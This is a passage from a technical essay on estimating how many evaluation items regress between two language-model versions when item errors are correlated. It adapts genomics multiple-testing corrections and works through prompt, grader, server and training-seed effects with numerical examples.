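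The two positions are compatible because Efron's defence is about bias and the complaint is about variance. Efron's argument is reassuring for a laboratory that runs hundreds of comparisons and wants a tolerable error rate overall. An evaluator who wants to know how many items one particular upgrade broke has more reason to worry about variance, because they have only one draw from the distribution.

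The size of that variance depends on whether the correlation is local or pervasive. Storey argued that dependence among genes was weak because it was what he called "clumpy dependence", confined to separate groups of perhaps a few to 50 or more genes. If he was right, the histogram would be nearly undistorted. He challenged critics to produce data that contradicted him.

Qiu, Brooks and colleagues (2005), in *The effects of normalization on the correlation structure of microarray data*, used a large set of childhood leukaemia samples. They calculated 15 test statistics for each gene from different subsamples, then measured the correlation between every pair of genes. In the raw data, 76% of pairs had a correlation above 0.5. Standard adjustments for measurement differences between samples reduced this to between 4% and 14%, depending on the method. Even independent simulated data gave 1.5%,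 because correlations calculated from only 15 values are noisy.

Qiu, Brooks and colleagues also picked 20 genes with especially many strong correlations. After the most effective adjustment, these genes still had correlations above 0.5 with an average of 1,255 other genes each, about a tenth of the total. These genes are not typical, and some of the correlations are noise. Still, the researchers concluded that if clumps exist, they must be at least ten times as large as Storey supposed.

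One of their simulations shows how local correlation can become pervasive. They simulated genes correlated only within separate clumps, then multiplied all the measurements in each sample by a common random factor, as a fault in the measuring equipment might. Genes in different clumps became highly correlated with each other, and the adjustments removed only part of this correlation.

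## Which kinds of dependence evaluation items have

Evaluations have counterparts to the clumps of genes and the faulty equipment. Ten questions about one passage form a clump. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before every item), the answer format, the grader and the servers that run the model affect all the items. Trials of a single item can also repeat each other. Real changes that affect similar items alike can look like correlated noise.

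| What the items or trials share | What it links | Effect on the count of regressed items |
|---|---|---|
| A passage, a template, or one problem in several translations | Small groups of items | Usually slight |
| A system prompt, answer format, grader or serving set-up | All items | Can shift or widen the null |
| Server conditions that make trials repeat each other | Trials of the same item | Standard errors are too small, so the null is too wide |
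| A skill that the upgrade improved or damaged | Items that need the skill | None, because the changes are real |

### Claims about one fixed prompt

Whether a shared prompt correlates the items' errors depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose the claim is only about how the two versions behave under this exact prompt. Each version has a fixed pass probability on each item. Each call to the model uses its own random numbers to choose words and carries nothing over from other calls, so a lucky answer on one item doesn't make a lucky answer on another more likely. The prompt may lower the pass probability of every item, but that changes the quantities the evaluator is estimating, not the errors in the estimates. The sampling noise is therefore independent across items, and the count needs no correction for the shared prompt, though it holds only for that prompt.

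The same argument applies to questions about the same passage, provided the model answers each in a separate call. It fails if the model answers several items in one conversation, if agents working on different tasks share files, or if a server fault corrupts many consecutive calls.

### Claims about the version in general

Customers write their own prompts, so they usually want to know whether the new version is worse under any reasonable wording. For that question, the evaluator's prompt is a single draw from the wordings someone might use. A *prompt-by-version effect* is the amount by which one wording favours one version over the other, compared with the average over wordings. All K trials contain the same effect, so running more trials can't average it out.

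Take an unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.5, and suppose the prompt-by-version effect has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the difference between the two scores is then

2 × 0.25/K + 0.1² = 0.5/K + 0.01

The usual standard error includes only the first term.

| Trials per version (K) | Sampling variance | Total variance | Null too wide by a factor of | Unchanged items with p < 0.05 |
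|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 3.3 | 55% |

"Unchanged" here means unchanged on average over wordings. With 500 trials of a single wording, more than half of unchanged items would look significantly different, because the evaluator has measured that wording's effect very precisely. Spreading 50 trials evenly over ten wordings cuts the prompt's share of the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, which leaves the null distribution only 5% too wide.

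The figures in the table apply when the effect of the wording varies independently from item to item, which widens the histogram. If the wording instead favours one version by the same amount on every item, the histogram shifts without widening. With K = 50, a typical effect of 0.1 against the new version would give 84% of the unchanged items negative z-values. The wording of real prompts probably has both a shared effect and one that varies by item.

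### How much prompts matter in practice

Published figures on prompt sensitivity often mix effects that matter when comparing two model versions with effects that cancel. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, gave each task five wordings. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the average score of all the models ranged from about 0.37 to 0.57 depending on the wording, while on many other tasks the wordings gave similar scores. Even a 20-point effect cancels in a comparison of two versions if it is the same for both.

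*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models invent, separates the two kinds of effect. It checks whether different wordings rank the models in the same order and how far each model's score moves. If the scores move a lot but the order stays the same, the wording has shifted all the models together. Mistral Large 4's average score varied widely, from 5.16 to 7.97 over six wordings, though some of that range is sampling noise because each new wording got only ten responses.

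*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) provides a clearer example of a prompt-by-version effect. It tested whether models reject flawed problems. Under one prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems and its successor, Opus 5.5, rejected all 18. Under another prompt, both rejected all 18. The upgrade looks like a large gain or no change at all, depending on the prompt. The second prompt also led GPT-6-Luna to wrongly flag 13 of 18 valid problems instead of 3. The samples are small, and Opus 5's improvement from 9 to 18 between the two prompts has a p-value of 0.0039 on its own but 0.094 after correction for the 28 planned comparisons.

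Even a modest prompt effect can distort the count. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of how well models find and exploit security holes, reworded each of its prompts once. Scores moved by 0.032 on average over 24 comparisons covering three models, which the paper reasonably describes as limited sensitivity. If those movements were normally distributed and unrelated between models, the prompt effect on the gap between two versions would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. For items with a pass probability of 0.5 and K = 50, a typical effect of that size would shift the gap by 0.4 standard errors. In the 6,000-item evaluation, this could give about 840 more of the 5,400 unchanged items negative z-values. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the 0.032, so the true prompt effect may be smaller.

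To measure the effect, an evaluator has to run the same items under several wordings on both versions. If each item has its own wording, a difference in results could come from either the wording or the item. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, used ten pairs of wordings but gave each item only one pair, so its results can only be used to compare the two wordings within a pair.

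### Answer formats, graders and servers

A single change in how a model formats its answers can make it regress on many items. Xu and Wu scored IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, both strictly and loosely, with the loose score allowing surface formatting errors. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Of 15,000 responses per model, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number of wrong responses barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

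The new version does break the format more often, so these regressions aren't just noise. But a single formatting habit may account for many of the regressed items in the strict count. Customers should count all of them if their software can't read a badly formatted reply, but those who can tolerate the formatting may find that far fewer items regressed.

If a language model grades the answers, its prompt is also a single draw from the many that could have been used. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a substantially reworded grading prompt as in effect "a new measurement instrument" that needs its own reliability check. Nobody seems to have a rule for writing a reliable one. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 grading prompts on six features of their wording, such as formality, and found no feature that consistently made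 different graders agree more. A grader that marks down the new version's style would lower scores across the whole evaluation, and repeated trials would just show the same drop.

Serving conditions matter most for agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Crashes caused by the test infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented many crashes without detectably changing the success rate (p = 0.40), mostly because the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, success rose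 by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use memory-intensive methods.

Running the old and new versions under different resource limits shifts the whole comparison. Identical limits remove this common effect but can still favour one version. On a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing large software packages and run out of memory, while others write a small program from scratch. An upgrade that changes this initial approach could make the item a regression under tight limits but not under loose ones. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, where five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

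Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it did not measure by how much. Such variation could have affected Xu and Wu's study, which tested the three models one after another between 30 July and 13 August. They kept the number of simultaneous requests at 36 and shuffled the order of the calls for each model. Shuffling keeps an hour of low pass rates from falling on one particular group of items, but it can't separate differences between versions from differences between dates. Alternating calls to the two versions would separate them.

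### Questions about the same passage

The standard correction for related questions is the *clustered standard error*, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to language-model evaluations from the social sciences. For n questions with scores s and average score s̄, it is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they are all identical, each group counts as one observation. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

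| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

For MGSM, the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. Miller's standard error measures how much a model's average would vary with a new set of passages or problems. Questions on a hard passage tend to get low scores together, and the formula counts this shared difficulty as correlation even when the random errors are independent. Using 0.28 as the correlation between the z-values of unchanged items would therefore be a mistake.

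Comparing two models on the same questions removes most of the shared difficulty, because a hard passage is usually hard for both. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to any number of models by splitting each score into effects of the model, group and question, plus noise. In simulations with 250 groups, the clustered standard error of one model's average was 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the strength of the grouping and the size of the groups. But in real data on six models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, grouping mattered little for differences between models. Allowing only for the 14 subject groups gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from subtracting the models' scores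 question by question.

The remaining possibility is that the new version is better or worse on a whole passage. The equation in Mandujano Reyes has no term for this, but Miller's version of the clustered formula for differences captures it. For a fixed set of items, such a change is real. In Xu and Wu's data, the average score on the 16 history questions in a general-knowledge test rose by 19.1 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the score on the whole test rose by 2.3. With 50 trials per question, the sampling error in the average of 16 questions is at most 2.5 points, so most of that rise must be real for those questions.

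Real changes that move together do not affect the null, because the null describes only unchanged items. The number of regressed items is just as valid if all of them are about chemistry. Grouping matters when the evaluator generalises to new passages or subjects, because the sample size is then closer to the number of groups than to the number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation, as Miller's are, understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. By the same reasoning, 14 subject groups are far too few for such error bars.

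### Trials that repeat each other

The standard error in a z-value assumes that an item's K trials are independent. If any two trials of the same version have correlation r, the true variance is 1 + (K − 1)r times the calculated one. At K = 50, a correlation of only 0.02 nearly doubles the variance and makes the null distribution 1.4 times as wide as assumed. The prompt effect in the earlier table is an example, because trials that share one wording have a correlation of about 0.02 when the claim is about all wordings.

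Trials are most likely to repeat each other at *temperature 0*, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Some variation remains even then, as in the Llama rerun described earlier. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers when a large Qwen model received one request 1,000 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

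The cause is again rounding error. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. When the software kept this order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number of processors can also change the output.

This variation is a poor substitute for random sampling. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same text through a small model alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed the preferred token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two candidates were nearly tied. Small changes add up over a long answer, and in a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. But batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave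 exactly the same error statistics, which suggests that the server was switching between a few fixed ways of doing the arithmetic rather than varying at random. With texts of 512 tokens, batches of 8, 16 and 32 had no effect.

Fifty trials at temperature 0 may contain only a few distinct answers, in proportions that depend on server load. An evaluator who treats them as 50 independent trials can get a tiny p-value from a difference in load. Ordinary random sampling largely avoids this because each trial draws fresh random numbers.

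Another reason Miller gives for not lowering the temperature is that it changes what the evaluation measures. For a one-word true-or-false answer, temperature 0 rounds the pass probability to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49, which hardly anyone would notice in normal use, becomes a fall from 1 to 0.

### Do training runs make independent errors?

Training is also random, so two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce models that disagree on some items. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a change in the recipe made the model worse at some items, because each version is only one draw from the models its recipe could have produced. A customer who wants to know how one released model behaves can ignore this randomness.

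Repeated training runs offer a simple test for a shared shift. If an item has probability p of being right in a random run, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). If items are independent, the variance of the average score over n items is the average of p(1 − p), divided by n, which equals half the average disagreement rate, divided by n. Any variance above this means that items tend to rise and fall together.

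*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures for BERT, an early language model, on the 9,815 development-set questions of MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two models that differed only in the seed for the final stage of training disagreed on about 8% of the questions. The average of p(1 − p) is half of that, or 0.04, so the predicted standard deviation of the accuracy is √(0.04/9,815), or 0.20%. Changing the seed for the first stage as well raised the disagreement to 10–11% and the prediction to 0.23%. The observed standard deviation was 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on the size of the model.

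Even weak correlation across many questions would have made accuracy vary much more than Zhong and colleagues observed. Suppose a fifth of the questions accounted for all the disagreement, each with p(1 − p) = 0.2, and every pair of them had a correlation of 0.05. The standard deviation of accuracy would then be about 2 percentage points, roughly ten times the observed value.

The size of the variation between runs isn't enough to show whether the tasks share a shift. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that repeated runs of the same model had standard deviations above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. Because the test has only 500 tasks, independent tasks would produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points if two runs disagreed on about 22% of them, which is quite possible.

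In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) made the most precise check of whether errors on different items are independent, using 60,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On a test of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.149%, compared with the 0.145% expected if errors were independent. The difference implies a shared shift of only about 0.03 percentage points. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If those results were independent, 21.97% would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did.

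Independence failed when training was short or unstable. With 4 passes through the training data instead of 64, the standard deviation predicted under independence was 0.22%, but the observed one was 0.56%. When Jordan repeated the final training stage of a large BERT model 1,000 times, the shared shift had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for a smaller BERT. The shared shift was also larger on test images unlike the training images, which is a reason for caution because evaluators often choose items unlike anything in the training data.

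Language models trained from scratch give mixed results. Madaan and colleagues reported the variation between their ten seeds together with a confidence interval for each score. Dividing the interval's half-width by 1.96 gives the largest standard deviation that independent items could produce:

| Test | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Most that independent items could produce |
|---|---|---|
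| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, scored by answer letter | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, scored by answer text | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.87 | 0.55 |

Scores varied more across seeds than they would if items were independent on BIG-Bench Hard and the letter version of MMLU, so a shared shift is likely on both. The two MMLU rows use the same questions, which suggests that the answer format is the cause. These models scored barely above chance when they had to choose a letter, and each seed may have favoured different letters, which would raise or lower scores on many items together. The figures average over checkpoints (saved copies) from all of training, including the early stages, when we would expect more shared variation based on Jordan's results.

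Developers can seldom afford to train a large model ten times with different seeds. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) instead used the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run, which they found was highly correlated with the variation between seeds. Checkpoint variation can show which tests are noisy, but treating neighbouring checkpoints as independent runs would be risky.

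An average score that varies no more than independence predicts is good evidence against a shared shift, but the null could still be too wide or too narrow. Positive and negative correlations cancel in the average score, but the null's width depends on the squared correlations, which don't cancel. Suppose some runs answer "yes" more often than others, which helps on half the items and hurts on the other half. If items have a correlation of 0.2 within each half and −0.2 between the halves, the average correlation is almost zero, and the average score varies no more than independence predicts. But the average squared correlation is 0.04, so a typical fluctuation would give the null a standard deviation of 1.13 or 0.85 instead of 1.

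Ruling this out requires looking at pairs of items. Jordan checked about 50 million pairs of images and found only five that departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points. For two images that the networks get right half the time, 2 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.08. If no pair exceeded that correlation, a typical fluctuation would change the width of the null by at most 6%. The two MNLI figures aren't enough for this check, but Zhong and colleagues released their models' individual predictions, so anyone could run it for BERT.

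## Correcting the estimate for correlated items

An evaluator can correct the count without knowing which items are correlated. The correction depends on the histogram of the unchanged items' z-values in the one comparison they ran. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* that an evaluator who knew this histogram and the number of unchanged items could keep the share of false alarms in that comparison below any chosen limit, however strongly the items depend on each other. The same information would also give the count, because subtracting the unchanged items from the total leaves the changed ones. Nobody has this histogram in practice, and the corrections differ mainly in how they estimate it.

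### The empirical null and its tails

The simplest correction is Efron's empirical null, which needs only the z-values from one comparison and shifts or widens with their histogram. However, a loss that is uniform across items goes undetected, and the estimated count becomes less precise.

Sun and Stephens also object to the curve's shape. Correlation mostly widens the shoulders of the histogram, whereas a wider normal curve also has much heavier tails. The table compares the two shapes for noise with a standard deviation of 1.10, a typical fluctuation for the BRCA genes. Each figure is the expected number of unchanged items below the cutoff, divided by the number expected under N(0, 1).

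| Cutoff | Correlated noise | Normal curve of the same width |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| −4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| −5 | 3.8 | 10 |

The middle column comes from a 2007 formula of Efron's, which *Model-free feature screening for categorical outcomes* uses to adjust its own tests. At a cutoff of −x, the multiple is

1 + A × xφ(x) / (√2 × Φ(−x))

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(−x) is the area under it below −x. The estimate of A is 0.683 minus the share of z-values between −1 and 1, all divided by 0.342.

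This avoids the heavy tails, but real changes also move z-values out of the centre. In the 6,000-item evaluation with independent items, 62.1% of the z-values lie between −1 and 1, so the estimate of A is 0.18 even though there is no correlation. The formula then predicts about 23 false alarms below −2.89, but the expected number is about 10.

### Fitting noise and true changes together

Sun and Stephens's program, *cashr*, takes in each case's estimated change and its standard error. It assumes that

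estimated change = true change + standard error × noise

and estimates the distributions of the true changes and the noise together. The true changes follow a spike at zero plus a mixture of normal curves of different widths, all centred on zero. The noise follows the expansion described earlier, a standard normal curve plus weighted copies of its first ten derivatives. The program improves one distribution while holding the other fixed, then swaps, until the fit settles. Penalties keep some of the noise weights small and push the null proportion up. Fitting 10,000 cases takes about six seconds.

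The program can separate the two distributions because the derivatives have short tails. They can produce many z-values near −2 but hardly any near −6, so the program attributes a long tail to real changes.

Sun and Stephens tested cashr on noise from their liver data. Each simulation had 10,000 cases, with 50%, 90% or 99% null and one of six distributions of true effects. They ran 1,000 simulations for each distribution, with a target of 10% false discoveries. In all 18 combinations, cashr's share of false discoveries had the lowest root-mean-square error from that target. Adaptive shrinkage, which is the same model without correlated noise, sometimes averaged nearly 20% false discoveries. When the noise was unusually wide, methods that ignore correlation reported too many false discoveries, and the empirical null was so conservative that it missed many real effects.

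These simulations tested lists of discoveries. The evidence on the null proportion is weaker because it comes mainly from the four liver histograms chosen as illustrations, where cashr recovered the distribution of true effects well.

The program's results on real data are at least plausible. In a leukaemia study of 7,128 genes, cashr identified 385 genes, the empirical null 282 and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure 1,579. The empirical null had a standard deviation of 1.58, although Sun and Stephens calculate that correlation is unlikely to produce a normal-shaped null wider than about 1.41. In the mouse-heart study described earlier, cashr identified no genes but estimated that about 2,060 of the 17,191 (12%) differed. The changes were too small to attribute to particular genes, since none had a local false discovery rate below 0.80. The empirical null gave a null proportion of 1.08, which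 is impossible because a proportion can't exceed 1.

For model upgrades, cashr's main weakness is that it centres the true changes on zero and does not penalise a shift in the noise, so it will tend to treat a uniform loss as noise, as the empirical null does. It performed well on a lopsided distribution of effects in the simulations, so a moderate surplus of losses may do little harm. It also needs accurate standard errors and z-values that would follow N(0, 1) over repeated comparisons. Five trials per item, or trials that repeat each other, don't provide these.

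### Splitting the trials into several comparisons

Zheng and colleagues estimate the null histogram without assuming its shape. They split the data into at least three parts and calculate a z-value for each case in each part. A changed case should have extreme z-values in every part, while an unchanged case with an extreme z-value in one part should have ordinary ones in the others. The method uses these patterns to estimate the null proportion and a separate null distribution for each part.

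In simulations with 1,000 tests, 200 real effects and five parts, the method's share of false discoveries averaged close to the 20% target in all six settings, including strong correlation between every pair of tests. In a breast cancer study of 1,114 genes, the method estimated that 22.3% of the genes (248) had changed, compared with 38.7% (431) for a method that removes shared factors, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the true number.

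Splitting the data works well for model evaluations if each part uses a different prompt wording. A wording that favours the old version on every item shifts one part's histogram, and the method allows a different null for each part. But it also requires the results for unchanged items to be independent across parts, and retraining probably violates this assumption, because an item that drifted down by 2 points will be slightly low in every part. The method also assumes a single group of changed cases, which doesn't fit a mixture of gains and losses. In the breast cancer study, Zheng and colleagues used two-sided p-values, which in a model evaluation would count changed items without showing how many regressed.

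### Removing shared factors

A *shared factor* is an unobserved influence, such as server load, that affects many items at once. In symbols,

zᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢW + eᵢ

where μᵢ is item i's true change in standard errors, W is the factor's value in this comparison, bᵢ is the item's sensitivity to it and eᵢ is the remaining noise. Leek and Storey (2008), in *A general framework for multiple testing dependence*, showed that accounting for a small set of such factors is enough to make the tests independent, however strong the dependence was. The thesis *Surrogate variable analysis* argues for estimating the factors rather than the correlation of every pair when there are many cases. An evaluation with 6,000 items has 18 million pairs but perhaps only a few shared factors.

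Applied to an evaluation, the method has four steps:

1. Record every item's score in every run of each version.
2. Subtract the item's average score for that version, which removes the upgrade's effect.
3. Look for patterns across runs that recur in many items, usually with principal component analysis.
4. Estimate each item's change again, with these patterns as extra explanatory variables.

This is impossible with one run per version, because step 2 leaves only zeros. Two runs per version allow at most two patterns, and eight allow at most 14.

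The method in Fan, Han and Gu's *Estimating False Discovery Proportion Under Arbitrary Covariance Dependence* (2012) needs only one comparison, but it requires a known correlation matrix. It extracts the matrix's largest factors until the remaining correlation is weak, estimates each factor's value from the z-values, and adjusts for those values when estimating the share of false discoveries. The theory assumes that changed cases are rare. The method suited their application, genetic variants, because the correlations follow from the genotypes in the study. Evaluators would have to estimate the matrix from repeated runs, and *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests* (2022) notes that the later extension to unknown correlations needs a precise estimate of the matrix.

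Factor removal can also improve the count itself. *Enhancing Signal Proportion Estimation Through Leveraging Arbitrary Covariance Structures* (2025) uses it to tighten a lower bound on the share of changed cases. Chen (2014) proved in *Consistent FDR estimation for adaptive multiple testing Normal means* that a Fourier-based estimate of this share converges to the true value for a class of correlations dominated by a few factors.

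Factor removal fails when a factor is correlated with the version, for instance because all the new version's runs happened on a busy day. Leek and Storey (2011), in *The Joint Null Criterion for Multiple Hypothesis Tests*, simulated a similar problem with 1,000 tests, about half of which depended on a hidden variable. In one simulated study the variable was correlated with the groups by chance, and the p-values of 400 null tests looked just like a mixture of real effects and nulls. They also analysed gene activity in 46 Moroccans with a plain test, factor removal and an empirical null, and got very different p-values from each. The researchers who collected the data had found coherent and reproducible biology only with factor removal. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that factor removal gave the right count.

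### When the correlations are known

If the correlations between items are known, one item's z-value helps interpret another's. Suppose the noise in two items of the 6,000-item evaluation has a correlation of 0.5, and the first item has a z-value of −2.5.

| Second item's z-value | Chance that the first item is unchanged |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 40% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −2.5 | 75% |

Shared bad luck is a likely explanation when both items have low scores. It is less likely when the second item's score is zero, so the first item's low score is then better evidence of a regression.

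An exact calculation for n items has to cover all 2ⁿ combinations of changed and unchanged items. Ten items have only 1,024 combinations, but the calculation is infeasible for 6,000 items. Karmakar, Heller and Rosset (2022), in *Inference with approximate local false discovery rates*, therefore use only each item's nearest neighbours. They proved that the best rule based on these neighbours still controls a close relative of the false discovery rate under any dependence, and that using more neighbours never reduces the expected number of real effects it finds.

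Their model assumes that each case changes independently of its neighbours. That seems wrong for test items, since an upgrade that damages a skill will probably lower the scores on several related items together. Two low scores would then be evidence of a shared regression, and the 75% in the table would be far too high. Evaluators also rarely know the correlations. Questions about one passage have independent noise if the model answers them in separate calls, so this method is mainly useful when the model answers several in one conversation.

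### Comparing the old version with itself

Evaluators can repeat the experiment when nothing has changed, which geneticists usually can't do. In a *same-model comparison*, they run the old version twice, label the second set of answers "new" and calculate the z-values as usual. Both sets need the same number of trials as the real comparison, because the shape of the histogram depends on that number. The closest equivalent in genetics is Sun and Stephens's random splits of the liver samples.

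One such comparison shows only one possible distortion. Suppose four same-model comparisons of the 6,000 items put 98, 131, 163 and 204 items below −2. The average is 149, compared with the 137 that N(0, 1) predicts. If the upgrade puts 372 items below −2 and 90% of all items are unchanged, the evaluator subtracts 0.9 × 149 = 134 and attributes the other 238 to regressions. Using the lowest or highest of the four counts instead of the average gives 284 or 188 regressions. The four counts also vary more than expected for independent items, with a standard deviation of 45 instead of about 12. That much variation would require an average correlation of about 0.02 between all pairs of items.

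| Source of noise | Does a same-model comparison capture it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes |
| Few trials, floor items and ceiling items | Yes, with the same number of trials |
| Trials that repeat each other | Yes, if the two sets come from separate runs |
| Differences between days or servers | Yes, if the sets differ in these as much as the two versions' runs do |
| A prompt or grader that favours one version | No |
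| Chance differences from retraining | No |

If the two sets of answers come from differently worded prompts, the null distribution is too wide, because it includes differences that would cancel out when two versions are compared on the same wording. Using the same wording for both sets avoids this, but the null then leaves out any advantage that wording gives to one version.

The largest omission is the effect of retraining, which slightly and randomly changes performance on many items. Comparing a model with itself misses these changes, so they will count as regressions or improvements. That suits a customer, but a developer judging the new recipe needs a different null, estimated by comparing two models trained on the old recipe with different random seeds.

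### Shuffling whole runs

Repeated runs also allow a better permutation null. The version described earlier shuffles the labels within each item separately, which destroys any correlation between items. Shuffling the labels of whole runs instead keeps each run's answers together, which preserves the correlation.

Suppose an evaluator runs each version three times on 400 unchanged items with pass probabilities near 0.5. The old version gets 225, 180 and 210 right, and the new version gets 170, 200 and 188, which is 57 fewer in total.

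| What the evaluator shuffles | Typical difference due to chance | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within each item | 24 | 0.01 |
| Labels of whole runs | 50 | 0.15 |

There are 20 ways to choose which three runs to call "new", and three of them give a total of 558 or lower, so the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. The loss looks significant under the within-item shuffle because shuffling within items makes a run's total vary by only about 10, while the actual totals range from 170 to 225.

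In a real example, Efron tests the average z-value of 15 related genes in two ways. Shuffling the labels of whole samples, which keeps each sample's gene measurements together, gave a p-value of 0.048. Comparing the average with those of random sets of genes, which ignores the correlation among the 15, gave 0.002.

To correct the count, the evaluator recalculates every z-value for each relabelling and examines each histogram separately, because pooling them would average out the distortions and give something close to N(0, 1). Real changes can also affect a relabelled histogram. If the runs come in pairs, one per version with the same wording on the same day, swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs cancels any change that is the same in every pair. With eight pairs, there are 70 such relabellings. They include the noise from days, servers and prompts that favour one version, but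 not the noise from retraining. The evaluator can still detect a uniform loss by comparing the centre of the real histogram with the centres of the relabelled ones.

### An order of work

If the claim is about one fixed prompt, the wording can stay the same, but the separate runs should cover different days and servers. If the claim is about any reasonable wording, the trials should cover many wordings. The next table assumes 40 trials per item per version and pass probabilities near 0.5. It also assumes that each wording's advantage to one version has a part shared by all items, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a part that varies by item, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column shows the typical error that the shared part causes in the count of negative z-values among the 5,400 unchanged items.

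| Wordings | Trials per wording | Null too wide by | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 34% | 286 |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 176 |
| 8 | 5 | 5% | 130 |
| 40 | 1 | 1% | 60 |

More wordings are always better, and they don't require more calls. The limit is how many sensible wordings the evaluator can write. Eight to ten seems a reasonable compromise, and is enough to estimate how much the results vary between wordings.

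With a budget of 600,000 calls for 6,000 items, the work could proceed as follows:

1. Spend 480,000 calls on eight paired runs, each with its own wording and day, and five trials per item per version. Alternate calls to the two versions.
2. Spend the other 120,000 on repeating the old version's half of four pairs on other days. Comparing the repeats with the originals gives a same-model comparison with 20 trials on each side.
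3. If that histogram is clearly off-centre or too wide, look for repeated trials or server problems before analysing the upgrade.
4. Calculate the z-values from all eight pairs, and estimate the null from the relabellings that swap four of them.
5. Estimate the number of regressed items, and repeat the estimate with cashr or an empirical null. If the answers differ greatly, report them all.

The count also needs an interval. The usual bootstrap, which draws runs at random with replacement, works badly here because it duplicates trials. With eight pairs, the z-values of unchanged items would have a standard deviation of about 1.37, and the expected number below −2 would rise from 123 to about 390.

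A safer method is to split the eight pairs into two groups of four and calculate the count separately from each. Halving the data doubles the variance of both the random noise and the run effects, but the standard errors grow to match, so each half's count should vary about as much as the full count does. If C₁ and C₂ are the two counts, then

variance of the count ≈ average of (C₁ − C₂)² / 2

over the 35 possible splits. Suppose the full estimate is 360 regressed items and the root-mean-square difference between halves is 170. The standard error is 170/√2 = 120. With only eight pairs, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 2.4 instead of 2, so it runs from roughly 75 to 645.

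This interval applies to the 6,000 items in the evaluation. To extend it to new passages or subjects, the evaluator should also resample whole groups of items with replacement, keeping each item's z-value fixed, and recalculate the count each time. The variance of these counts is then added to the variance from the runs. This sum includes some of the noise twice, so the interval is somewhat too wide.

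## Lower bounds that do not need independent items

The interval from 75 to 645 regressed items is too wide to be a useful estimate, but someone deciding whether to delay an upgrade may only need to know that at least 75 items got worse. A *lower bound* is a number that the true count very probably equals or exceeds. Some lower bounds are valid no matter how strongly the items are correlated.

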